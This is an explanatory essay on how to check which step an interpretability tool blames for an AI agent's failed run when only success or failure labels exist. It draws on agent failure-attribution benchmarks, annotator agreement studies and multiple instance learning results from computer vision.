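# Validating which step an interpretability tool blames for an agent's failure when only outcome labels exist

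## What is the problem, and who has faced it before?

Failure attribution means finding the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns, calling tools such as search engines and databases and reading what they return. A transcript is the ordered record of one run, and each message, action or tool call in it is a step. Transcripts can run to hundreds of steps, and *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert can take hours to diagnose a single failed run by hand. Software that does this automatically would be useful, but only if someone could check that it identifies the right step.

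In an example run of ten steps, a shop owner asks an agent how many orders went to Lyon in March. At step 1 the agent writes a plan. At step 2 it looks up the shop and gets back two similar account numbers, and at step 3 it queries the order database with the wrong one. At step 4 it gets an error message saying there are no order records for this account. From step 5 to step 9 it retries with different date formats, city spellings and filters, but never changes the account number. At step 10 it answers that no orders went to Lyon. The true figure was 41, and the run is marked "failed" in the log.

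Suppose an interpretability tool, meaning software that reads a language model's internal numbers as well as its text, scores each step for blame and gives step 8 the highest score. Step 8 is the fourth retry and looks bad, but the agent made the mistake at step 3. Readers know this only from the story above. An engineer with ten thousand such logs knows only that each run failed. That label is equally consistent with blaming step 3 or step 8, so the engineer needs another way to tell whether the tool is wrong.

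An outcome label marks a whole run as a success or a failure, while a step label identifies the faulty step, such as step 3. Outcome labels are easy to get wherever a program can check the final answer. Step labels need a person who understands the task, and Yeh and colleagues call them ambiguous as well as costly. The tool gives each step a number called an attribution score. The highest score is usually meant to fall on the decisive step, which is roughly the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

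Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe almost the same case as the example in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* An agent gives a tool a plausible but wrong argument, then gets error messages and retries without success. A method that scores steps one at a time picks the last retry. They call this downstream contamination, meaning that later steps look worse than the original error because they inherit it.

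Many step-scoring tools start from an outcome scorer, a model that learns from outcome labels to predict whether a run fails. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to predict eventual failure from the agent's internal activations at the last token of its action in each round. They tested three small models in a crafting game and a simulated web shop, with 800 runs for each pairing of model and environment. In most pairings, the predictions were informative after the first round, when a scorer that saw only the agent's visible behaviour barely beat chance. Stopping runs that were predicted to fail cut the generated text by up to 60%, while about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded were allowed to continue.

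That scorer predicts outcomes well, but this isn't enough to score individual steps. A high failure score after round 1 doesn't necessarily mean that round 1 contains the mistake, because the task may simply be hard for that model. In the Lyon run, the score would probably rise at step 4, when the error message arrives, and keep rising through the retries. All of those predictions would be correct, even if the mistake came before step 4.

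### How a tool gets a score for each step

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Most of the tools below use hidden states, which can come from a model other than the agent. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues point out that a separate open model can process the transcript of an agent whose internals nobody outside the company can see. The scores then describe how the second model processes the transcript, which is slightly less direct evidence of why the agent failed.

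A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that takes a hidden state and returns a score. If only whole transcripts are labeled, the probe has to pool many hidden states into one prediction. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) distinguishes scoring every item and then pooling the scores from pooling the hidden states and then scoring once. Only the first order gives each item a score directly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages token scores, so it gets a heatmap over tokens without extra work. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several pooling rules on a different target, high-stakes conversations. Plain or weighted averages over all tokens did best overall, and reading only the last token did poorly. They evaluated the rules against the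 label of the whole conversation, so the ranking is little evidence of which rule gives high scores to the right tokens. A cruder method skips pooling. For mathematics problems, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, copied the final label onto every step of the solution and trained on those labels.

One way to score a step is to add up the attention weight on its tokens. Each attention head in a language model spreads a total weight of one over the tokens that came before. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had small open models read failed transcripts and measured where each head's weight went just before the model named the step at fault. Some heads put most of their weight on the right step fairly often, and the researchers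 combined the votes of up to five of these "locator heads". They used step labels to find these heads, so without such labels someone would need another way to choose among a model's hundreds of heads.

**Gradients.** A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, define the influence of a reasoning step $s_i$ on a later step $s_j$ as

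$$I(s_i, s_j) = \left\| \frac{\partial \sum_{t \in s_j} P_t}{\partial E_{s_i}} \right\|_F$$

where $P_t$ is the probability that the model gave token $t$, $E_{s_i}$ holds the input numbers for the tokens of $s_i$, and the double bars measure the overall size of the result. A relative of this method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight path from an uninformative input to the real one; *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) combines the token scores into scores for stretches of reasoning.

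Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied gradient-type methods to real agent failures in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They scored how much each input token pushed a model towards a wrong token and away from a right one, on failed runs that averaged 12,374 tokens. They could find a clean pair of wrong and right tokens in only 17% of 300 failures. For most of that 17%, the heatmap of scores showed something sensible, such as a relevant instruction with too little weight. They left scoring whole steps to later work.

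**Distance from normal.** Here the tool learns what hidden states look like in ordinary runs and scores a step by how far it strays. OAT, the method of Yeh and colleagues, learns from 100 successful runs to reconstruct each step's hidden state, and the score is the squared error of the reconstruction:

$$e_t = \| h_t - \hat{h}_t \|^2$$

SOAP, from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, builds its reference from failed runs instead. Both methods are appealing because neither needs step labels for training. But a step can be at fault without being unusual. Agents routinely query databases with account numbers, so step 3 of the Lyon run may look more ordinary than a fourth retry, which is rarer.

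All of these differ from asking a language model to read the log and name the step that caused the failure. Such a judge uses only the text and returns a step number, perhaps with a reason that a person can dispute. Zheng and colleagues tested twelve models as judges on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with step labels that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. The best judge found the labelled step in 52% of the short runs, which average about nine steps. The best result on the much longer hand-crafted runs was 39%. Probes trained on step labels and applied to small models beat those same models used as judges, but not the strongest judges. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short runs, the probe found the labelled step 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the model as a judge.

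Nikankin and colleagues compared gradients with a judge for ranking the steps of mathematical reasoning by importance. They removed steps, starting with those ranked least important, and measured how little of the reasoning was enough to reach the right answer. The gradient ranking required less of the reasoning than the judge's in all ten pairings of model and problem set. It also beat a random order in nine of them, but only by two to four percentage points, a smaller margin than the comparison with the judge suggests.

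All the accuracy figures for agent runs in the last two paragraphs depend on the step labels in Who&When. Without such labels, a judge is no easier to check than a probe.

### The same problem in pictures

Computer vision researchers faced this problem about a decade ago. They wanted models that could find the duck in a photograph, but they had millions of photographs with labels such as "duck" and very few with the duck outlined. Learning to find the relevant part of an input from labels on whole inputs is called weakly supervised localization.

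The founding example for deep networks is class activation mapping, from 2016. An image classifier of the right design computes a grid of numbers in which each cell corresponds to a region of the picture. Its last stage averages over the grid and weights the result to get a score for "duck". Averaging and weighting can swap places without changing the total, so one can apply the "duck" weights to each cell first and look at the grid before averaging it. That grid is a map of how much each region added to the score:

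$$\text{score}(\text{duck}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

where $m_i$ is the value of region $i$. A threshold on the map then gives an outline or a box. The network never saw a box in training. One complaint came up early: the maps favoured the most telling part of an object, a duck's head for example, and missed the rest.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, describe the whole field as a case of multiple instance learning, an older and more general setting. The learner gets bags of items. Each bag has a label and the items have none. Under the standard assumption a bag is positive if and only if it holds at least one positive item, which Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, write as

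$$y(B) = \max\{y(x_1), \dots, y(x_n)\}$$

with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. A model that follows the formula literally scores every item, takes the highest item score as the score of the bag, and learns by comparing that one number with the bag's label. The item with the highest score is then the natural candidate for the positive one. Negative bags teach more than positive ones here, because a negative label settles every item in the bag while a positive label leaves open which item earned it.

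Choe and colleagues treat an image as the bag and small overlapping patches as the items. Jia and colleagues mention tissue-slide scans and long time series as other uses, since an anomaly usually occupies one small region while the label covers the whole scan or series. In text, *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) treats a generated answer as a bag of tokens with one label for whether it contains a fabrication. Agent transcripts fit the same scheme, with "failed" as the positive label.

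| Bag | Items | Label on the bag | What one hopes to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Patches | "Duck" | The patches that show the duck |
| Tissue slide | Tiles | "Tumour" | The tiles with tumour cells |
| Recording | Moments | "Alarm sounds" | When it sounds |
| Generated answer | Tokens | "Contains a fabrication" | The fabricated words |
| Transcript | Steps | "Failed" | The step at fault |

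The last row fits less well than the others. A photograph with a duck in it must have patches that show the duck, but a failed run may have no step to blame in this sense. Subhnil and colleagues found that, in the mathematics they studied, the most common kind of wrong solution was to a problem the model could hardly ever solve from the start. A successful run may also contain a real mistake that the agent noticed and fixed, so a success label does not show that every step was correct, whereas a "no duck" label does show that no patch contains a duck.

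### Where a transcript is not a bag

Standard multiple instance learning assumes that items are "neither dependent nor ordered" (*SafeMIL*, 2025). A patch of a photograph that shows a duck's head still shows it after the patches are shuffled. But an agent's steps are dependent and ordered, so step 8 of the Lyon run makes no sense before step 3.

The model's hidden states at step 8 also depend on steps 1 to 7, which it has already read. Nikankin and colleagues measured a similar effect with probes that predict whether a step of mathematical reasoning matters. The probes lost 10 to 20 points of accuracy when the model was given the step without the reasoning before it. So a high score at step 8 might be a response to the retry, or to the wrong account number that the model read five steps earlier.

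Jia and colleagues trained a model on mathematical solutions with labels for the final answer only. They used prefixes of each solution (step 1, steps 1 to 2, and so on) as the items, because the correctness of a single step is hard to define once an earlier one is wrong. For the Lyon run, the true labels of the ten prefixes would be 0, 0 and then eight 1s, and the first 1 marks the mistake. But the last prefix contains the entire run, so it is enough to predict the outcome. When they pooled the scores by taking the maximum, the model soon gave meaningful scores to the last prefix and a trivial value to all the others, which meant it was scoring only the outcome. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which every prefix keeps some weight. Photographs don't have this problem in the same form, because no single patch contains the rest of the picture.

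Agent researchers have one advantage, because an agent can sometimes be rerun from the middle and a photograph cannot. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes an ideal test in which the researcher keeps the transcript up to a chosen step, replaces the action there with the right one, and lets the agent and its environment continue. With the correct account number at step 3, the Lyon run would probably end in 41. Yeh and colleagues doubt that this test is practical in most settings, because it requires extra runs and an environment that can be restored to its state at any step. Restoring the environment may be easy after a lookup in an order database, but it would not be if the agent had sent an email at step 2.

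## What counts as the right step to blame?

Checking a blame score requires a right answer to compare it with, and researchers have had four different ones in mind. The first is the step that the outcome scorer relied on when it predicted failure. The second is the step that a person would mark after reading the transcript. The third is the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The fourth is the full set of steps that contributed to the failure.

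In the Lyon run these answers differ. An outcome scorer may well rely on step 4, where the error message appears, or on the retries after it. A human reader would probably mark step 3, where the agent queried the wrong account. But a reader who attributes the choice between two similar account numbers to bad luck might mark step 5, where the agent had just read that the account held no order records but kept using it. Step 3 is the decisive step. The contributing steps are step 3, the five retries and step 10, where the agent reported zero orders when it had only failed to find any.

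| Target | Answer in the Lyon run | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Step the scorer relied on | Probably 4 or a retry | Tests on the scorer itself |
| Step a person would mark | 3, perhaps 5 | Asking several people |
| Decisive step | 3 | Correcting the step and continuing the run |
| All contributing steps | 3 and 5 to 10 | Judging every step |

A tool that gives step 8 the top score has missed the decisive step but found a contributing one, and it may also have correctly shown what the scorer used. Faithfulness is how well attribution scores reflect what the scorer used, and localization accuracy is how often the top-scored step is the labelled one. If a scorer predicts failure from retries, a perfectly faithful tool will point at retries, and its localization accuracy will be poor.

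### The decisive step

Most work on agent failures uses the definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, published along with the Who&When benchmark. They wrote it for teams of agents that take turns. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose that agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$. Keep everything before $t$, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, let the later steps follow from it, and call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the correction turns failure into success:

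$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \iff Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

Several mistakes in one run can pass this test. The Lyon agent could have switched to the other account at step 5, or at step 8, and still have found the 41 orders. Zhang and colleagues therefore take the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1} t$$

Applying the definition takes judgment, because it covers only mistakes and someone has to decide beforehand which steps are mistakes. Without that restriction, the blamed step would nearly always be step 1, because a plan that happened to contain the right account number would have made the Lyon run succeed too.

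Zhang and colleagues also leave unclear what happens after the correction. They write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes every later step correct, so the new run succeeds whatever the original mistake was, and even a harmless slip in the plan counts as decisive. The phrase could also mean that the agent continues as it normally would, but then some failed runs have no decisive step. For example, if an agent has to report two figures and gets each wrong at a different step, correcting either step still leaves the other figure wrong.

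Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each a team of agents built for one question, and each produced one short run. The other 58 runs are much longer and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. All the questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of real-world tasks for AI assistants. Three experts divided the runs among themselves and spent about 84 hours on them in total. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain, discussed those until they all agreed, and then checked one another's work.

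The experts read the logs and visited the websites that the agents had visited. A decisive-step label in Who&When is therefore an expert's opinion about what a correction would have done, so it belongs in the table's second row as much as its third. Re-running the agent from the corrected step could test that opinion, but *Who Broke the System?* warns that such tests can give unstable results because changing one step alters later prompts and tool results.

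### Contributing steps and missed recoveries

Yeh and colleagues dropped the counterfactual test. By their definition, a step contributes to the failure if it meets two conditions:

- The action is wrong given the task and the steps before it, meaning that it contains a fabrication, makes a faulty tool call, or fails to deal with an earlier tool error.
- Nothing later corrects the error, and it contributes to the failure.

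They give two reasons. Complex failures often come from several compounding errors, as with the two wrong figures above. Annotators also cannot carry out the test, because they have no guaranteed correct action to substitute and no way to regenerate the rest of the run.

Both reasons seem right to me as criticisms of the test, but the second condition is still causal, because an annotator who decides that an error "contributes" has to imagine what would have happened without it. The definition makes that judgement easier because it no longer has to be about one step alone. But the definition also no longer identifies where things first went wrong, since seven of the ten steps in the Lyon run qualify.

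*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead blames a single step, but sometimes a later one. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, labels the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to catch it, the label goes on the verifier's step, because the system could still have recovered until then. If the shop had paired the Lyon agent with a checker that reviews answers before they go out, and the checker had missed the error, the label would move from step 3 to the checker's step.

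Even descriptions of a single project can differ on which step to blame. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces AgentRx, a diagnostic framework with 115 hand-labelled failures, and describes its aim as finding the moment when a run becomes unrecoverable. The instructions in *AgentRx* (2026) are to scan forward and stop at the first failure that no later step resolves. For the Lyon run, these instructions lead to step 3, but the run became unrecoverable only at step 10, when the agent gave its answer.

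### Why later steps look worse

Downstream contamination, where later steps look worse than the error they inherit, is easy to find in real transcripts. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues give examples. In one short run, an agent submitted code that looped over an empty search result and crashed. The step-by-step score peaked on the crash report, one step after the bug. In a longer run about the price of posting a DVD to Colombia, a browsing agent ignored an instruction to look up DHL, opened a FedEx rate tool and came back with an empty form. The coordinating agent recorded FedEx as done, and every later turn built on that. In a third run, the score peaked on the last message, which only restated the wrong answer.

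SOAP, their method, tries to undo the effect by passing some of the later scores back:

$$\tilde{S}(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma B_i$$

Here $S(s_i)$ is the original score of step $i$, and $B_i$ is an average of the scores of later steps, weighted by how strongly a language model attends to step $i$ while reading each of them. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the correction raised localization accuracy from 39% to 48% on the short Who&When runs, but only from 33% to 34% on the long ones. Either contamination matters less in the long runs or attention is a poor measure of it there, and the experiment doesn't show which.

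Contamination is an error only if the target is the decisive step. If the user wants to know what the outcome scorer relied on, a high score on the last retry may be correct. The retry also counts as a contributing step under Yeh and colleagues' definition. So a complaint that a tool "blames the symptom" can't be judged until the tool's user has said which of the four targets it was meant to find.

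### How far people agree

Chen and colleagues measured agreement before their annotators had talked to one another. They collected 220 failed runs from three systems, one of them a single agent that repairs software. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected from chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, so on steps the annotators disagreed about 36% as much as chance labelling would predict. The experts then settled the uncertain cases together, which produced one label per run but doesn't show that whoever changed their answer was wrong.

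Some disagreement comes from missing information. Who&When records each agent's outputs but not all of its inputs, and Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. TraceElephant includes the inputs, and hiding both them and the system description cut one automated method's step accuracy from 30% to 17%.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that much of the disagreement about which step to blame would remain even with full information. Two competent analysts can have different ideas of how the task should have gone. If one expects the agents to search the web first and the other is happy for them to start by writing code, they will find fault with different steps, even though neither has misread anything.

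MP-Bench, built from 289 runs, measures how much experts disagree about which steps caused a failure. Three experts, interviewed and tested beforehand, independently marked every step in every run as failure-inducing or not, gave a reason, and described what the agent should have done instead. This took about 346 hours. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as failure-inducing, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Disagreement between experts reached about 60%.

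These figures look far worse than an alpha of 0.64, but the tasks differed. The TraceElephant annotators chose one step per run, while the MP-Bench experts could mark any number. A lenient expert would therefore mark many steps that a strict one would not, even if they agreed about the main cause. I still take the 56% as a warning against treating one person's label as the truth.

In and colleagues keep all the marks and rank the steps by how many experts chose them. They also rank the steps by how often a language model chose them over three separate runs, and compare the two orders using nDCG, a score that gives most credit for placing the widely agreed steps near the top and equals 1 for a perfect order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system's runs, against 0.13 for a random order, and 0.79 against 0.31 on the shorter runs from automatically built systems. They conclude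 that language models had looked poor at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. The scores are well above chance, but they are weaker evidence that the benchmarks were the main reason, since nDCG gives partial credit and a model can earn a fair score without putting the most important step first.

### When no step is at fault

A failed run may contain no mistake by the agent. The task description may be ambiguous, the test that grades the answer may pass and fail at random, or the software environment may be broken. If the answer key for the Lyon question had contained an old figure, a flawless run that ended in 41 would be labeled "failed". A tool that reports its highest-scored step would still report one for that run, because some step always has the highest score.

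In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang had human annotators sort coding agents' failures by whether the agent or the task was responsible. The annotators agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.929 (kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance). Another version of the paper covers 158 labelled failures from two benchmarks and reports that the share of defective tasks differed significantly between them. People seem to find it much easier to agree on whether the agent was to blame than on which step was, though the two results come from different kinds of task.

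The same researchers built AutoTriage, a judge that can run code and tests and read error logs before it decides. Its best version, based on GPT-5.2 Codex, reached a kappa of 0.833. Weaker models consistently blamed the task too often and constructed plausible defences of the agent. A weak judge will therefore overuse a tool's "no step at fault" option, although the option is necessary.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the grader and the environment before assigning any fault to the agent. One way is to rerun the same task with a different agent, test set-up or environment and see whether it still fails. For validation, this means removing runs with broken tasks from the test set, or labelling them as having no step at fault, so that tools aren't scored on finding a faulty step where none exists.

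### Scoring a tool against the labels

The strictest measure is exact step accuracy, the share of runs in which the top-scored step is the labelled one. It is easy to understand, but it gives no credit for a near miss. A tool's score is also worth comparing with a simple baseline, such as always naming the last step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that this baseline scored 12% on the long Who&When runs, compared with 17% for a GPT-4o judge.

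A tolerance window counts near misses as correct. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, also allow for runs with several accepted answers. If $T_i$ is the set of accepted steps for run $i$ and $\hat{t}_i$ is the tool's choice, the choice counts as correct within $k$ steps when

$$\min_{t \in T_i} |\hat{t}_i - t| \le k$$

Accepting answers within a few steps of the right one can hide most of the difference between tools. DeFA traces how information passes from step to step before it blames one. With the GLM-5.2 model, it found the exact step in 52.7% of Who&When runs, while the same model reading the whole log found it in 17.9%. Within three steps, the figures were 71.7% and 68.5%, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log did better than DeFA, at 72.8% to 69.0%. Most Who&When runs have ten steps or fewer, and in a ten-step run, a tool that always blames step 5 is within three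 steps of seven of the ten possible answers.

Top-$k$ accuracy has a similar weakness. It counts a run as correct if the labelled step is among the $k$ highest-scored, which suits an engineer willing to read a shortlist. On the short Who&When runs, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found the labelled step in SOAP's top five 91% of the time and in OAT's 86% of the time, but five steps is more than half of an average run there. The highest-scored step was the labelled one 48% of the time for SOAP and 17% for OAT. On the long runs, where a shortlist of five saves more work, SOAP's top five contained the labelled step 51% of the time and OAT's 38%.

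When the label is a set of steps, the usual score is F1, which measures overlap. For a predicted set $P$ and a labelled set $L$ it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap L|}{|P| + |L|}$$

In the Lyon run, seven steps are labelled as faulty. A tool that returns steps 7, 8 and 9 gets an F1 score of 0.6 even though it misses the original mistake at step 3, while a tool that returns only step 3 gets 0.25. F1 is a sensible measure for finding every faulty step, but it is misleading for deciding what to fix first.

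Agent-level accuracy measures only how often a method names the responsible agent in a team, which is much easier than naming the step. *Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026) scores sets of agents and error types this way, without naming a step. In tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues on the long Who&When runs, a GPT-4o judge that read the whole log named the right agent 59.77% of the time and the right step 6.90% of the time. Each test set had 29 of these runs, so 6.90% is two runs. The runs average 52 turns but fewer than six agents, and a judge can name the right agent for a reason unrelated to the actual mistake. In a single-agent run like the Lyon one, agent-level accuracy is 100% by default.

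Scores for finding the exact step have risen a great deal since the task was new. In 2025, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tried found 14.2% of the labelled steps, and even the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not good enough for practical use. In October 2026, DeFA reached 52.7% on the same benchmark. It reached 80.3% on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a larger successor to that benchmark with deliberately inserted faults.

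*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that learns from step labels which words and word fragments distinguish the faulty step from the others in its run. The paper reports that the method found the labelled step 90.86% of the time across all 6,257 text runs of Who&When Pro. On the natural failures in TraceElephant, it found the labelled step 27.06% of the time, which was still better than the two earlier trained methods in the comparison. The inserted faults in Who&When Pro may be easier to spot, but its runs also have fewer candidate steps, about six on average compared with about 27 in TraceElephant, and the method had only 218 TraceElephant runs to learn from and be tested on.

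## Can outcome labels alone show which step is at fault?

Benchmarks such as Who&When can score a tool only because people marked the faulty steps. With only outcome labels, even a very accurate outcome scorer may not make up for the missing marks, because the steps that most raise its prediction of failure may not be the faulty ones. Choe and colleagues proved that the analogous problem can occur with photographs even when the scorer is perfect.

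### Ducks and water

Their argument gives the learner every advantage. It assumes that each patch of a photograph shows one cue from a finite list, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. It also assumes that the learner knows, for every cue, the exact probability that a photograph containing it has the label "duck". This probability is the posterior, $p(Y=1 \mid M)$, where $M$ is the cue and $Y=1$ means that the label is "duck". The learner uses the posterior as the patch's score and marks every patch at or above a threshold as duck. Choe and colleagues illustrate this with a threshold of 0.35 and the following made-up values:

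| Cue | Posterior | Part of the duck? | Marked as duck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Body | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Water | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Feet | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Dirt | 0.1 | No | No |

The learner marks the water and misses the feet. A threshold of 0.45 would drop the water but still miss the feet, and a threshold of 0.25 would find the feet but keep the water. Their Lemma 3.1 makes this general. Write $M^{fg}$ for a cue that belongs to the object (foreground) and $M^{bg}$ for one that doesn't. Some threshold marks exactly the right patches if and only if

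$$\frac{p(Y=1 \mid M^{fg})}{p(Y=1 \mid M^{bg})} \ge 1$$

for every such pair of cues, leaving aside pairs that have zero probability. In words, every part of the object must predict the label at least as well as everything in the background does. The proof is short. If the condition holds, a threshold fits between the two groups of scores. If a threshold already separates them, every object cue lies above it and every background cue below, so no ratio can be less than 1. (A technical assumption rules out ties.) For feet and water the ratio is 0.75.

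More training data or a larger network can't fix this because the learner already has the exact posterior. Choe and colleagues concluded that some location labels are necessary, and they re-tested published methods on that basis.

The posterior of 0.3 for feet is odd, though, because a patch that really shows a duck's feet can only come from a photograph with a duck in it. Under the standard rule of multiple instance learning, its posterior should therefore be 1, and no background cue could have a higher one. The lower figure makes sense if a goose's feet look the same at that scale, or if some photographs of ducks are labelled as something else. So the lemma matters only where the target, or something indistinguishable from it, also appears in negative examples. That may be a minor problem with photographs, but it is routine with agents that recover from their mistakes.

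### Wrong arguments and retries

Suppose that an engineer's logs contain a certain kind of wrong argument, like the account number in the Lyon run, in 20 failed runs and 5 successful ones. Retries appear in 36 failed runs and 4 successful ones. The exact posteriors for failure are

$$p(\text{fail} \mid \text{wrong argument}) = \frac{20}{25} = 0.80, \qquad p(\text{fail} \mid \text{retry}) = \frac{36}{40} = 0.90$$

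When a run contains both a wrong argument and a retry, a scorer with these posteriors scores the retry higher. The ratio in the lemma is 0.89, so every threshold that flags the wrong argument also flags the retry. The scores still reflect outcomes correctly, because runs with retries do fail more often.

Choe and colleagues suggest changing the data instead of the method. Their supplement rewrites the ratio for feet and water using Bayes' rule:

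$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{feet})}{p(\text{duck} \mid \text{water})} = \frac{p(\text{feet} \mid \text{duck})}{p(\text{water} \mid \text{duck})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})}$$

Adding photographs of lakes without ducks makes water more common overall, which raises the last factor and leaves the one before it unchanged. The equivalent for agents is to collect successful runs that contain retries. Adding 40 such runs, none containing the wrong argument, lowers the posterior for a retry to 36/80 = 0.45, so the wrong argument ranks first. Six would have been enough to reverse the order here. Adding failed runs with the wrong argument and no retry would also work, but it would take 26.

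This takes little effort if the engineer knows which runs to collect. Deciding that a retry is only a symptom is harder than seeing that water isn't part of a duck, because someone has to read logs and work out what went wrong. That is most of the work of making step labels, and the engineer has to repeat it for each new symptom.

The added retries must also follow the right kind of error. Making a tool time out at random is an easy way to produce successful runs with retries, but hidden states carry information about what came before each retry. A scorer that reads them can therefore treat a retry after a time-out and a retry after "no order records for this account" as separate cues, and the posterior for the second would stay high. To lower it, the engineer needs runs in which the agent got that error, retried and recovered, and many of those runs will also contain the wrong argument.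 If all 40 did, the posterior for the wrong argument would drop to 20/65 = 0.31, and the retry would again have the higher posterior, at 0.45. In this example, the remedy works only if at most 19 of the 40 added runs contain the wrong argument.

For some symptoms no suitable runs exist. The Lyon run ends with the answer that no orders went to Lyon, and every run of that task with that answer is a failure by definition. So the posterior for that last step is 1, and more runs won't change it. Doran and Ray (2014) describe the same problem in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*. If every picture with a spoon also has a fork, and vice versa, the labels can't show which one the user was interested in.

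### A test with bait

A scorer can also predict outcomes well from something that isn't in the failed runs at all. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built a test for this. They call it a unit test, after the small checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code. It uses artificial bags whose items are lists of 16 numbers:

1. Every bag contains background items, which are random noise centred on zero.
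2. Positive bags also contain between one and four positive items. These are noise too, but either more spread out or centred on one.
3. During training, each negative bag also contains a bait item, with all its numbers close to −10. Positive bags have no bait.
4. At test time the bait switches sides, so that every positive bag has it and no negative bag does.

A model can fit the training data by learning either that a bag is positive if it contains a positive item or that a bag is positive if it lacks the bait. The bait is much easier to spot, but the second rule violates the standard assumption that only the presence of something can make a bag positive. After the switch, the first rule still works, while the second is wrong every time.

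Raff and Holt measure success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive bag above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model fails the test if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing, because it has learned something that makes it usually rank negative bags above positive ones once the bait moves.

Attention pooling failed the bait test, with an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in testing. This popular method computes a hidden vector for each item, averages the vectors using weights set by a small network, and classifies the average. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), which introduced it, says that in a positive bag the high weights should ideally fall on the positive items. According to *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), later work has often treated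 the weights as reliable estimates of the item labels. In the bait test, the model's predictions on the training bags were perfect, but it classified a bag as positive because the bait was missing. No item in the bag corresponds to the missing bait, so a heatmap of the weights would have highlighted something irrelevant whichever item had the highest weight.

Three other widely used networks gave the same result. Two of the neural methods passed: mi-Net, which scores every item and takes the maximum, and CausalMIL, which infers a label for each item.

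Raff and Holt warn that their tests can expose a faulty method but can't certify a correct one. They also tested single-instance learning, which copies the bag's label onto every item, as Subhnil and colleagues did with steps of mathematics. It passed, even though it ignores the multiple-instance assumption by design. The tests are also limited for finding faulty steps because they measure AUC on whole bags. Even when a method respects the assumption, passing doesn't show that its top-scored item is the positive one.

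The result also depends on what makes a bag positive. In a second test, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of item, and the bait works as before. The figures below are the training AUC followed by the test AUC.

| Method | One positive item is enough | Two kinds of item needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 1.000, then 0.000 | 1.000, then 1.000 |
| mi-Net | 0.998, then 1.000 | 0.999, then 0.000 |
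| CausalMIL | 0.999, then 1.000 | 0.745, then 0.500 |
| Single-instance learning | 1.000, then 0.998 | 0.861, then 0.732 |

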